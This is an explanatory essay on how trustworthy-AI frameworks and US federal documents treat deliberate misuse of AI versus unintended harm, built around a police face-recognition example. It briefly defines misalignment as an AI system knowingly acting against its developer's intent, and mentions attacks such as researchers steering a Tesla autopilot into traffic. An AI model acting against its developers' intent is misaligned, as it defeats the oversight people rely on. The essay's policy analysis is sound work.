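# How AI governance frameworks handle deliberate misuse and unintended harm

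## What counts as deliberate misuse, and what counts as unintended harm?

A trustworthy-AI framework is a set of principles, requirements or management steps intended to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems deserve trust. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many of them. Two of the best known are the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. These frameworks are mostly written for organisations that mean well and want to avoid errors, biased results and accidents. But people also use AI to harm others on purpose, and sometimes the organisation running the system does so itself. Whether a framework covers such cases depends partly on what counts as deliberate misuse. Writers on AI define the term differently, so the same event can be misuse under one definition but not under another.

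The developer builds a system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of recorded incidents, that one organization can be all three. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and the people who type into it are the users. If OpenAI built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI would be the developer, the insurer would be the deployer, and the insurer's customers would be the users.

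### One police tool, three harms

Suppose a police force buys a face-recognition tool that compares an uploaded picture with a database of named photos and with street-camera footage, then returns the closest matches. Three cases follow in the same year. In the first, the false match, detectives upload a blurred still from a robbery, the top match is wrong, and they arrest an innocent person. In the second, the stalking officer, an officer uploads pictures of a former partner to find out where that person goes in the evenings. In the third, the protest list, a commander orders staff to run footage of a peaceful demonstration through the tool and list who was there.

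The false match is the more familiar case, and Hoffmann finds at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. According to CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, one known source of such errors is training on pictures of mostly lighter-skinned people, which leaves some systems worse at telling darker-skinned people apart. The protest list also has real counterparts, some far harsher. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites the Chinese government's use of face recognition and related tools in its persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

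The software works correctly when the commander's staff use it to compile the protest list. The names are right, and a more accurate version would produce a better list. Nobody has broken into the software or ignored the supplier's instructions. The supplier sold it to police for putting names to faces, so this is its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for a system.

### What writers mean by "misuse"

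Unintended harm is harm that nobody involved meant to cause. It can result from errors, bias, poor oversight or badly chosen settings. Several terms here come from Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm. Hoffmann describes a voice-recognition program that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English exam for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The program flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers should have seen that something was badly wrong, but they ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions.

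Harm by design comes from a system built for a harmful purpose, such as an app that produces fake nude pictures of real people. Hoffmann also includes weapons, even those that armies may lawfully use, so calling a harm "by design" does not mean the harm is wrong. In an attack on an AI system, by contrast, an outsider makes someone else's system behave wrongly, leak data or stop. Hoffmann reports an experiment in which researchers found flaws in Tesla's autopilot that an attacker could exploit to steer the car into oncoming traffic.

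Definitions of misuse differ on whether the harm must go against the developer's intent. In a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally causing harm with an AI system "against the intent of the developer". Hoffmann's definition has the same condition. Anderljung and Hazell don't mention the developer. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence.

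The stalking officer counts as a misuser on either definition, but the definitions disagree about the protest list. Anderljung and Hazell count it as misuse, since they give repressive surveillance by governments as an example. On the definition that Hoffmann and the DeepMind paper share, it is not misuse if the supplier has no objection to it. It is also not harm by design, unless the supplier built the tool with such lists in mind, and it is hardly unintended, since the commander ordered it. In that case, Hoffmann's classification has no category for an event that most people would consider central to the subject.

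These definitions refer to the developer because they are meant to help people choose interventions. Shah and colleagues sort risks by what a developer can do about them. A developer who wants to stop hostile users needs safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that make harmful use harder, such as refusals, access limits or monitoring. Hoffmann likewise wants to know which party an intervention should target. The condition about the developer is sensible for those purposes, but it is a poor test of whether somebody has wronged somebody else. Developers can be indifferent or complicit, and users can defy a developer without malice, as in Hoffmann's example of a pupil who gets a chatbot to do the homework.

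"Misuse" is hard to define partly because the word raises three separate questions: who intends something, whether they intend only the act or also the harm, and whether the use goes against the developer's wishes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adds a useful fourth by separating intent from competence, meaning whether a model succeeds at something unwelcome or fails at something people wanted. The police examples differ on nearly all of these questions.

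| Event | Who intends what | Does the tool work? | Against the supplier's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | Detectives intend an arrest; nobody intends to arrest the wrong person | No | No |
| Stalking officer | The officer intends the search and the intrusion; the force intends neither | Yes | Yes |
| Protest list | The commander intends the search and the exposure; staff may intend only to obey | Yes | No |

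From here on, deliberate misuse means using an AI system on purpose in a way that harms people or violates their rights, whether or not the user thinks it wrong and regardless of what the developer wants. EU law has a narrower term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that a provider should expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The broader definition invites dispute. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful depends on one's values, which makes misuse a "contentious and political concept", and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Tying the definition to rights reduces disagreement but doesn't end it, since a government that wants lists of protesters, for example, will usually say that it is keeping order.

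### Intent as a scale

Criminal lawyers have worked on intent for much longer than AI researchers have, and they divide it into degrees. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in the United States, has four. A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is that person's "conscious object", and *knowingly* when aware that the result is practically certain. A *reckless* person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A *negligent* person fails to notice such a risk but should have. Pure accident falls below all four, and nobody is at fault for it. The drafters wanted these terms to replace older ones such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which "have no fixed meaning", according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The word "malicious" may have the same problem in writing about AI.

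The same wrongful arrest can fall almost anywhere on this scale. A police chief is reckless if he has read test results showing that the tool often confuses darker-skinned people and still tells detectives to arrest on the top match alone. He is negligent if he never asked for test results. If he commissioned tests and demanded independent evidence before every arrest, but an unlucky coincidence still led to a wrongful one, it was an accident. The person arrested cannot tell which of these happened, and a database entry that reads "wrongful arrest after false match" doesn't show it either.

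Harm that nobody intends can still be almost certain when a tool is used many times. Suppose, with invented figures, that the force runs 50,000 searches a year and one in 10,000 ends in a wrongful arrest. The expected number of wrongful arrests is then five, and the chance of getting through the year without any is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%. A chief who has seen these figures is practically certain that the tool will lead to wrongful arrests, but doesn't know who will be arrested. That meets the Code's definition of knowledge, read literally. Yet hardly anyone would put this chief in the same category as the stalking officer, and most frameworks would classify the arrests as errors.

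The Code also treats intent separately for the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result, so a person can intend an act without intending the harm it causes. A fatal crash in 2018 shows why this distinction matters. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount that an Uber self-driving car detected its victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers meant to disable the brake but did not intend the death. "Misuse" is therefore the wrong word, though "accident" understates their responsibility.

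In the protest list case, the commander intends the conduct, knows the circumstances (the marchers are peaceful), and either wants or is practically certain of the result, which is that the marchers will learn that the police have their names. The commander may sincerely believe that this is lawful and right. Under the Code that belief is normally no excuse, because an offence does not ordinarily require knowing that one's conduct is illegal.

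Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum and that many incidents fall in the middle, where developers or deployers failed to consider the consequences or recklessly disregarded harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders can rarely see how an organisation made its decisions, so Hoffmann counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers may have no better option, but this rule groups reckless deployers with unlucky ones. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) try to define part of the middle ground. They compare a system built to harm with a weapon, and a general-purpose system with a hammer, which its owner can use to hurt someone deliberately or by accident. They also identify "inappropriate deployments", where somebody puts an immature system into service or misunderstands what it can do. They class these as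 unintentional but still hold both the builder and the user responsible.

### Safety and security

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line by intent: safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. If noise corrupts the message, Bob can detect the error by recomputing the checksum and comparing the two numbers. But the checksum doesn't protect against an adversary, Eve, who can change the message and use the same formula to compute a correct checksum for her version. To stop her, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

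In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) separates deliberate misuse from unintended harm by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means preventing the surroundings, often hostile people, from harming the system. Khlaaf insists that safety covers harm from a system's purpose as well as from its failures, so a system that does exactly what its owners specified can still be unsafe.

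Whether the protest list is a safety problem or a security problem depends on whose definitions are used. For Lin and colleagues, it is not a safety problem, because the harm is intended, and it does not fit their formal definition of security, which covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. For Khlaaf, it is a safety problem, because a working system is harming people around it. It would be a security problem for François and colleagues, who say in passing that security "addresses intentional misuse". Lin and colleagues also observe that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" for nearly everything, including malicious use. A reader therefore cannot infer from a framework's promise of a safe and secure system alone that anyone has considered a case like this.

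The same goes for threat models, which describe who might do harm, what they want, what they can do and how they would go about it. Chin notes that the term implies a threat actor, which makes it awkward for accidents. Khlaaf adds that threat modelling in security work is meant to protect the system from outsiders. A police force that drew up a threat model for its search tool would list hackers, and a conscientious force would also list officers with private grudges. The model would cover the protest list only if the force listed its own command as a threat.

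### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It sorts the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Brundage and colleagues complained that work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintentional problems, such as algorithmic bias, than to people who set out to do harm. They also called bias an "unintentional" form of misuse, so they did not reserve the word "misuse" for deliberate harm.

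The political threats include repression, which is the use of state power to watch, silence or punish people for their opinions, identity or political activity. They also include political manipulation, which is covert, deceptive or exploitative influence on voters, officials or public debate, as opposed to open persuasion. Brundage and colleagues judged harm "from the victim's point of view", so the protest list qualifies whatever the commander and the supplier think of it. Taken literally, that standard is too broad, because a robber whom the police correctly identify is also worse off. With a standard based on rights, we can distinguish the robber from the marcher.

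Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out harms that arise when nobody is malicious, such as those caused by competitors cutting corners on safety to keep up with one another. A year later one of them, Allan Dafoe, took up the omission with Remco Zwetsloot. They wrote that AI risks were by then usually divided into accidents and misuse, and that this division directed attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Their example of a longer chain is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

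Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural, and suggest recognising them by asking whether the level of risk would stay much the same if one person had behaved differently. By that test, the protest list is a structural risk as well as misuse. A different commander might have refused to order it, but if a tool cuts the work of naming ten thousand marchers from months to an afternoon, every later commander will face the same temptation and need just as little effort to act on it. Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, now list structural risks as a separate area alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), and they stress that the areas overlap. They then set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which are harder for a developer to supply.

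## What do trustworthy-AI frameworks say about deliberate misuse?

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. They address misuse mainly under one requirement, "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's official summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), calls this requirement the only way that "also unintentional harm can be minimized and prevented".

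The word "also" in that sentence implies that another part of the guidelines has already dealt with intentional harm, and that robustness is there for people with good intentions.

### Where the emphasis came from

The reasoning is plainer in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI released for consultation in December 2018. Trustworthy AI then had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The group justified the second on the grounds that "even with good intentions, a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". Bad intentions therefore belonged under ethical purpose, which meant respecting fundamental rights, the law and certain core principles. But the draft also had a "primordial and underlying assumption" that developers, deployers and users comply with fundamental rights and all applicable regulations.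 It assumed that its readers had no ill intent, so it wasn't really written for people like the commander who orders the protest list.

The draft did discuss people who misuse AI deliberately. Its section on discrimination warned that "those in control of algorithms" may seek biased outcomes to exclude certain groups. It also warned that people with the power to control AI could manipulate others "on an unprecedented scale" if nobody could tell machines from humans, and it called for AI designed to protect citizens from "governmental and private abuses". The first two warnings are missing from the final text. The only deliberate wrongdoers still mentioned in its fairness requirement are companies that exploit consumers' biases or fix prices.

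The draft's technical discussion of intentional harm was about hacking, in which an attacker makes a system follow "a different course of action than its original purpose". In the protest list example, by contrast, the software does what the police bought it to do.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it. Under the rules of procedure, they were to adopt the text by consensus. The hurry came partly from a series of reports about ethically problematic behaviour by AI practitioners, "often also occurring involuntarily or in ignorance", and guidance is a good remedy for ignorance. The guidelines were also voluntary, so they were naturally written for organisations willing to follow them.

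The members also disagreed about the uses closest to repression. The draft has a section on "critical concerns", including identifying people without their consent, large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The group acknowledged at the start of the section that members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. Smuha reports that on the most controversial points, such as whether to list artificial general intelligence as a concern, members often didn't divide by stakeholder group, which suggests that the companies alone don't explain the disagreement.

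Other guidelines of that period had similar priorities. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that 60 contained some version of "do no harm". This was typically a general call for safety and security, or a statement that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. The more specific risks included intentional misuse, such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. Although the review predates most of the frameworks discussed below, it suggests that the EU group was following an existing convention.

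### What the Cambridge researchers asked for

More than 500 people commented on the draft, including Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. The group had invited suggestions for further methods of achieving trustworthy AI. Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* offered fifteen, mostly taken from the 2018 report.

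Some of the fifteen measures make a system harder to attack. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software will behave as intended, and red teaming means paying experts to attack your own system before others do. Other measures limit who gets a dangerous capability. Under "central access licensing", customers use a model through its provider's service without holding a copy, so the provider can limit how fast they use it, block some large-scale harmful applications and sue abusers for breach of terms. Avin and Belfield also proposed assessing the risks of sensitive research before publishing it, building access restrictions into AI chips, and, in some circumstances, monitoring hardware, talent, code and data much as inspectors monitor fissile material.

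The final guidelines clearly reflect three of these requests. The draft said only that "adversarial test and bounty hunting can be considered", while the final text recommends red teams and bug bounties that reward outsiders for responsibly reporting weaknesses. These bounties come close to the disclosure procedures that Avin and Belfield wanted. The final text also calls for whistle-blower protection, where the draft only included a question about whether employees and third parties could report problems.

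The most relevant addition to the final text was a general statement that, for a system to count as secure, its makers should take account of "potential abuse of the system by malicious actors" and take steps to prevent it. A footnote cites section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, a passage on malicious use that Avin and Belfield had quoted in their response. Comments seem to have influenced the addition, but with 500 commenters nobody can be sure whose did.

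The final version contains none of the proposals for limiting access, which included licensing, pre-publication risk assessment, secure chips and the monitoring of resources. Avin and Belfield had also praised the draft for treating robustness and safety as separate requirements, but the group merged them. The group mostly adopted measures that a well-meaning company can apply to its own product and left out those that would keep the product away from people who mean harm. Whistle-blower protection is a valuable exception because it can still work when the wrongdoer is the management.

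### The assessment list

The group turned its seven requirements into questions that an organisation can ask itself. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that the group published the final version in July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants. The list is the best place to check what the guidelines require in practice.

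The robustness section of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) begins with a question about whether a system could have damaging effects in the event of "design or technical faults, defects, outages, attacks, misuse, inappropriate or malicious use". This list does not separate accidents from deliberate misuse. A later question is about threats "to the AI system" and gives design faults, technical faults and environmental threats as examples. The only question devoted to misuse appears beneath it: "Did you assess the risk of possible malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use". The organisation must then define how critical the consequences of faults or misuse would be.

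The group asks what the organisation did about several other hazards, including what measures it took to minimise addiction, counteract the loss of workers' skills and mitigate manipulation. But for malicious use, an organisation can truthfully answer yes after rating the risk as high and doing nothing to reduce it.

Manipulation gets more attention, but the group mostly treats it as a side effect. It asks about interference with people's decisions in any "other unintended and undesirable way", and about procedures to stop a system from "inadvertently" affecting human autonomy. This wording does not cover a campaign that sets out to deceive voters.

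Still, a police force that worked through the whole checklist in good faith would be better protected than the robustness questions alone suggest. Under data governance, the group recommends limiting access to qualified staff and logging who looks at what, the control most likely to catch the stalking officer. Under society and democracy, it urges care in political settings, for instance where AI systems might "amplify fake news, segregate the electorate, facilitate totalitarian behaviour". It also advises every organisation to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, before starting the checklist, and a force that answered the assembly question honestly would not go ahead with the protest list.

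The list is for self-assessment, so it relies on organisations to answer honestly. They may pick the elements they "see fit", and the group disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. An organisation that wants a tool for repression can skip the question or answer it falsely. The group also asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, but the organisation answers that question itself too.

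Neither EU text is likely to change now. The European Commission notes that the group's mandate has ended. The EU AI Act, which is legally binding, has since come to cover much of the same subject.

### The OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under its principle on robustness, security and safety, systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Misuse is therefore one of the conditions a system should withstand, and the wording does not distinguish careless users from malicious ones.

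The governments made that distinction when they revised the principles in May 2024. AI actors should now have safeguards to address "risks arising from uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The governments put this wording in the principle on human rights and democratic values rather than the one on safety. That seems the right place for it, because a system can violate somebody's rights while working perfectly. The revision also added a reference to misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI. "AI actors" include organisations that deploy or operate a system, so the duty applies to the police force, but only as the party that installs the safeguards. If the force's own command misuses the system, the people responsible for the safeguards are the same people the safeguards are meant to stop.

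The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to naming the deployer as a wrongdoer. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Its principle on safety and security covers the usual "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)". The commander's case fits neither description well, because the commander wants the list and nobody is attacking the system. But under a separate principle on proportionality, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The Recommendation also addresses states "both as AI actors and as authorities" that make the rules, so it covers governments as operators who might do these things.

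The Recommendation prohibits using AI for the purpose of mass surveillance, so no amount of accuracy or testing can make that use compliant. The prohibition is vague, however, because it sets no threshold at which surveillance becomes "mass". A police commander would argue that listing the people at one demonstration is targeted policing. The Recommendation also isn't binding.

### NIST and ISO

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary process for organisations to map, measure and manage a system's risks, and to govern that work. NIST borrows its definition of safety from an international standard: a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Rights aren't on that list, so a system that accurately names peaceful marchers counts as safe under this definition. NIST covers misuse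 under security and resilience, in wording that treats it as something that happens to a model: resilience extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data".

NIST's broader account of harm is much better because it includes harm to a person's civil liberties and to democratic participation. An organisation following the framework should therefore at least record the marchers as people at risk. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the organisation decides what to do next. A force that cares little about the marchers' privacy can follow the process, record the harm, judge it tolerable and carry on.

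The Generative AI Profile, a companion document that NIST published in July 2024, shifts the emphasis towards misuse. NIST writes that many of the risks "originate from human behavior", including abuse, misuse and "unsafe repurposing", whether or not the people involved are adversarial. Several of the profile's twelve risk categories, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and large-scale disinformation, depend largely on someone intending harm. That person is usually a user or an outsider with access to the model, and NIST expects the organisation reading the profile to stop them. NIST has also drafted separate guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

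In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Political manipulation is most likely to come up under misinformation, so removing those references would narrow the framework's coverage of deliberate harm.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify organisations against it. The organisation must assess what a system's deployment, "intended use and foreseeable misuse" would mean for individuals, groups and societies. A further control requires it to ensure that people use the system as intended. This would help against the stalking officer, whose searches fall outside the intended use. It would not prevent the protest list, because identifying people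 by their faces is the use the supplier's documentation describes. A more promising control requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's own role. Like whistle-blower protection in the EU guidelines, it at least allows for the possibility that the employer is the source of the problem. In 2025 the same bodies added ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments.

The table compares the texts on the points that matter for intent.

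| Framework | What robustness or safety guards against | How misuse appears | Who must act | Is the deployer a possible wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Unintentional and unexpected harm; attacks | A duty to consider and prevent abuse by "malicious actors" | Developers and deployers | Only by implication, through the lawful and ethical components |
| EU assessment list, 2020 | Faults, attacks, misuse | A question: was the risk assessed? | The organisation assessing itself | Indirectly, in the questions on rights and democracy |
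| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | Failure in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions | A condition to withstand in 2019; a duty to have safeguards since 2024 | All AI actors | No; the deployer installs the safeguards |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Unwanted harms and vulnerability to attack | A prohibition on mass surveillance and social scoring | States above all, and other AI actors | Yes, including the state |
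| NIST framework, 2023 | Danger to life, health, property or the environment; attacks | An aspect of resilience | Any organisation that adopts it | No |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | As above, plus risks specific to generative AI | A main source of risk | Any organisation that adopts it | Rarely; the focus is on users and outsiders |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Risks that the organisation identifies | A required part of the impact assessment | The certified organisation | Barely; staff can report concerns |

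### Does "lawful" already rule out repression?

The EU guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and a system that fails any of the three isn't trustworthy. A defender of the guidelines would therefore object to judging them by their robustness requirement alone, because the use of AI for repression would fall under the other two.

The drafting history supports this defence. Commenters complained that the 2018 draft mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to stave off binding rules. In response, the group set up a small legal task force, and the old component of ethical purpose was split into lawfulness and ethics. Smuha explains that a system could then count as trustworthy only if it was lawful and ethical "on top of being" robust. The split also covers governments that legalise their own abuses. The group wrote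 that laws "can at times be out of step with ethical norms", so a repressive statute might make the protest list legal without making it trustworthy. Under the guidelines, if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

This is right as a reading of the text. The EU guidelines do not permit the protest list. They are based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects assembly, expression and privacy. Even the High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft counted freedom from surveillance and coercion as part of individual liberty.

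But the group gave its readers much more help with robustness than with lawfulness. For robustness, it offered tests, fallback plans, accuracy measures and red teams. The final guidelines expressly do not deal with lawfulness in detail, and they assume that everyone will meet their existing legal duties. An engineer who wants to prevent a false match will find pages of advice, but one who suspects that the client wants to identify protesters will learn only that this would be wrong and that people who report it should be protected.

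Smuha considers it unfair to blame the group for this, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and a group of experts cannot make law. The members did what they could by urging the EU, in a second document that June, to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. This defence clears the group, but it also implies that the guidelines depended on legislators to deal with people who ignore them.

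The defence is weaker still for NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. Both tell organisations to identify the legal requirements that apply to them, but those requirements depend on where the organisation works, and neither framework is backed by anything like the Charter. In a country that allows the police to list peaceful protesters, a force could meet its legal requirements, document its impact assessment, keep every search within the intended use and pass its audit.

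## How often do governance documents and recorded incidents involve misuse rather than failure?

The best-known frameworks mostly treat misuse as one more hazard for a well-meaning organisation to manage, but these few texts may not be typical. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 684 US federal documents about AI, including executive orders, agency guidance, laws and proposed laws.

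### What 684 federal documents cover

The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. Hung and colleagues kept the US federal ones whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used scores for how fully each document covers each of 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3 means it sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

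Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring. Researchers chose it after a pilot in which they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot.

The table gives the results for the risks that matter most here. "In detail" means a score of 3.

| Risk | Kind of harm | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Mentions that are in detail |
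|---|---|---|---|---|
| System vulnerabilities and attacks | Attack on an AI system | 332 | 49% | 73 (22.0%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Unintended | 261 | 38% | 71 (27.2%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Misuse | 160 | 23% | 62 (38.8%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Misuse, mostly political | 130 | 19% | 50 (38.5%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 112 | 16% | 48 (42.9%) |
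| Unfair discrimination | Mostly unintended | 87 | 13% | 37 (42.5%) |
| Power centralization | Structural | 21 | 3% | 1 (4.8%) |

The counts for fraud and cyberattacks may be swapped. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues print the description of cyberweapons under the title "fraud" and the description of fraud under the title "cyberattacks". They also report that only 20% of the documents in the fraud group mention the finance sector, which is surprisingly low for fraud but less surprising for weapons. Both categories are misuse, so a swap would not affect the comparison with failure.

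These figures only partly support the claim that governance is built around unintended harm. Political misuse comes up in 130 of the federal documents, about half as many as the 261 that mention unreliable systems. But the risk mentioned most often is attack by outsiders, which is deliberate. Political misuse also comes up more often than unfair discrimination, the standard example of unintended harm, although Brundage and colleagues complained in 2018 that bias was getting more attention than malice.

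Documents that mention political misuse are more likely to discuss it in detail than those that mention unreliability. The gap between the two topics is therefore much narrower among documents that go into detail (71 for unreliability, 50 for political misuse). This is probably because reliability and security have become stock phrases. Almost any document about buying or using AI can call for "secure and reliable" systems in passing, whereas a document that mentions disinformation is more likely to be about it. As an example of a passing mention, Hung and colleagues cite documents that order officials to draw up a roadmap for handling security vulnerabilities but give no criteria for assessing them.

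The rows also can't be added up to compare all misuse with all failure, because one document can mention several risks. The number of documents that mention some kind of misuse could be anywhere from 160, if every document on political misuse or cyberattacks also mentioned fraud, to 402, if there were no overlap. Unreliability appears in 261 documents, which is within that range, so these totals don't show whether misuse or failure is more common.

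The more serious problem is that the 130 documents on political misuse do not all concern the same wrongdoer. The category covers disinformation campaigns, "malicious surveillance", and automated censorship and propaganda, so a bill against foreign deepfakes counts the same as a bill to stop American police from tracking protesters. National security is the most common sector, appearing in 415 documents, but the coding does not record whether an agency appears as the victim of misuse, the defender against it or the culprit. Nobody can tell from these totals how many of the 130 documents would restrain officials who order the tracking of protesters.

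The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs the mapping, warns that the model tends to record coverage where a document only uses the language of governance. In an earlier version of the *AI Governance Map*, the group found that the model interpreted one category, "governance failure", too poorly to draw conclusions from the results. Errors of this kind matter most for risks that few documents mention. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the model wrongly finds a mention in 2% of the documents that lack one and never misses a real one. About nine of the 261 mentions of unreliability would then be false, but so would 13 or 14 of the 21 mentions of power centralization. If the model does err in this direction, even fewer documents mention power centralization than the count suggests.

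The group has also mapped the whole archive, which held more than 1,000 documents on 23 March 2026, and the ranking is similar. The five most common risks are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Misuse is not among them, and power centralization is again near the bottom. This is weak confirmation because most of the archive is American and the federal documents make up much of it.

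### What a mention is worth

AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it, including general criminal law. Someone who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud, whether or not any statute mentions voice cloning. The stalking officer may well have broken existing laws against stalking. Criminal law mainly deals with deliberate harm, so legislators may reasonably have felt less need to write new rules about it, and a low count could mean that older law already covers it.

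This defence is limited because older law also covers unintended harm, through negligence, product liability and discrimination law, and AGORA mostly leaves out those laws too. Another limit is that criminal law is least useful against the protest list, because the police who drew up the list would have to enforce the law.

A second reason for caution is that a document can mention a risk without protecting anyone from it. The 684 documents include proposals that may never become law, and some of those that did pass took well over a year. Hung and colleagues found one that took 664 days. Each document also counts equally, so a fellowship programme for weather researchers has the same weight as a major executive order. Even a top score shows only that a document spells out its measures, not whether they work.

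Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a stricter scale that takes enforcement into account. Franklin scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks, giving 0 if an instrument doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it refers to the risk, 2 if it has some provisions against it and 3 if those provisions have an enforcement mechanism. The average score was 0.64. Only 2% of the scores, about a dozen out of 609, were a 3, and nearly all of those were for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. This is one person's scoring and another reader might be more generous, but the share of 3s would probably still be low.

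Franklin also argues that companies' own policies give little attention to concentrated power because no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. The same reasoning applies to a police force writing rules about its own command.

### What goes wrong in practice

Governance documents show what officials thought worth writing down. The AI Incident Database is the best evidence of what has actually happened, and it had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, when Hoffmann's study of them was published.

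Three of Hoffmann's six mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. *AI failure* covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. In *failures of human oversight*, people who should have caught a system's mistakes let them through. *Integration harm* comes from putting a working system into a setting where it does unintended damage. For example, Chicago's police installed a network of gunfire-detecting microphones. Its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, which doubled the number of such dispatches. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911.

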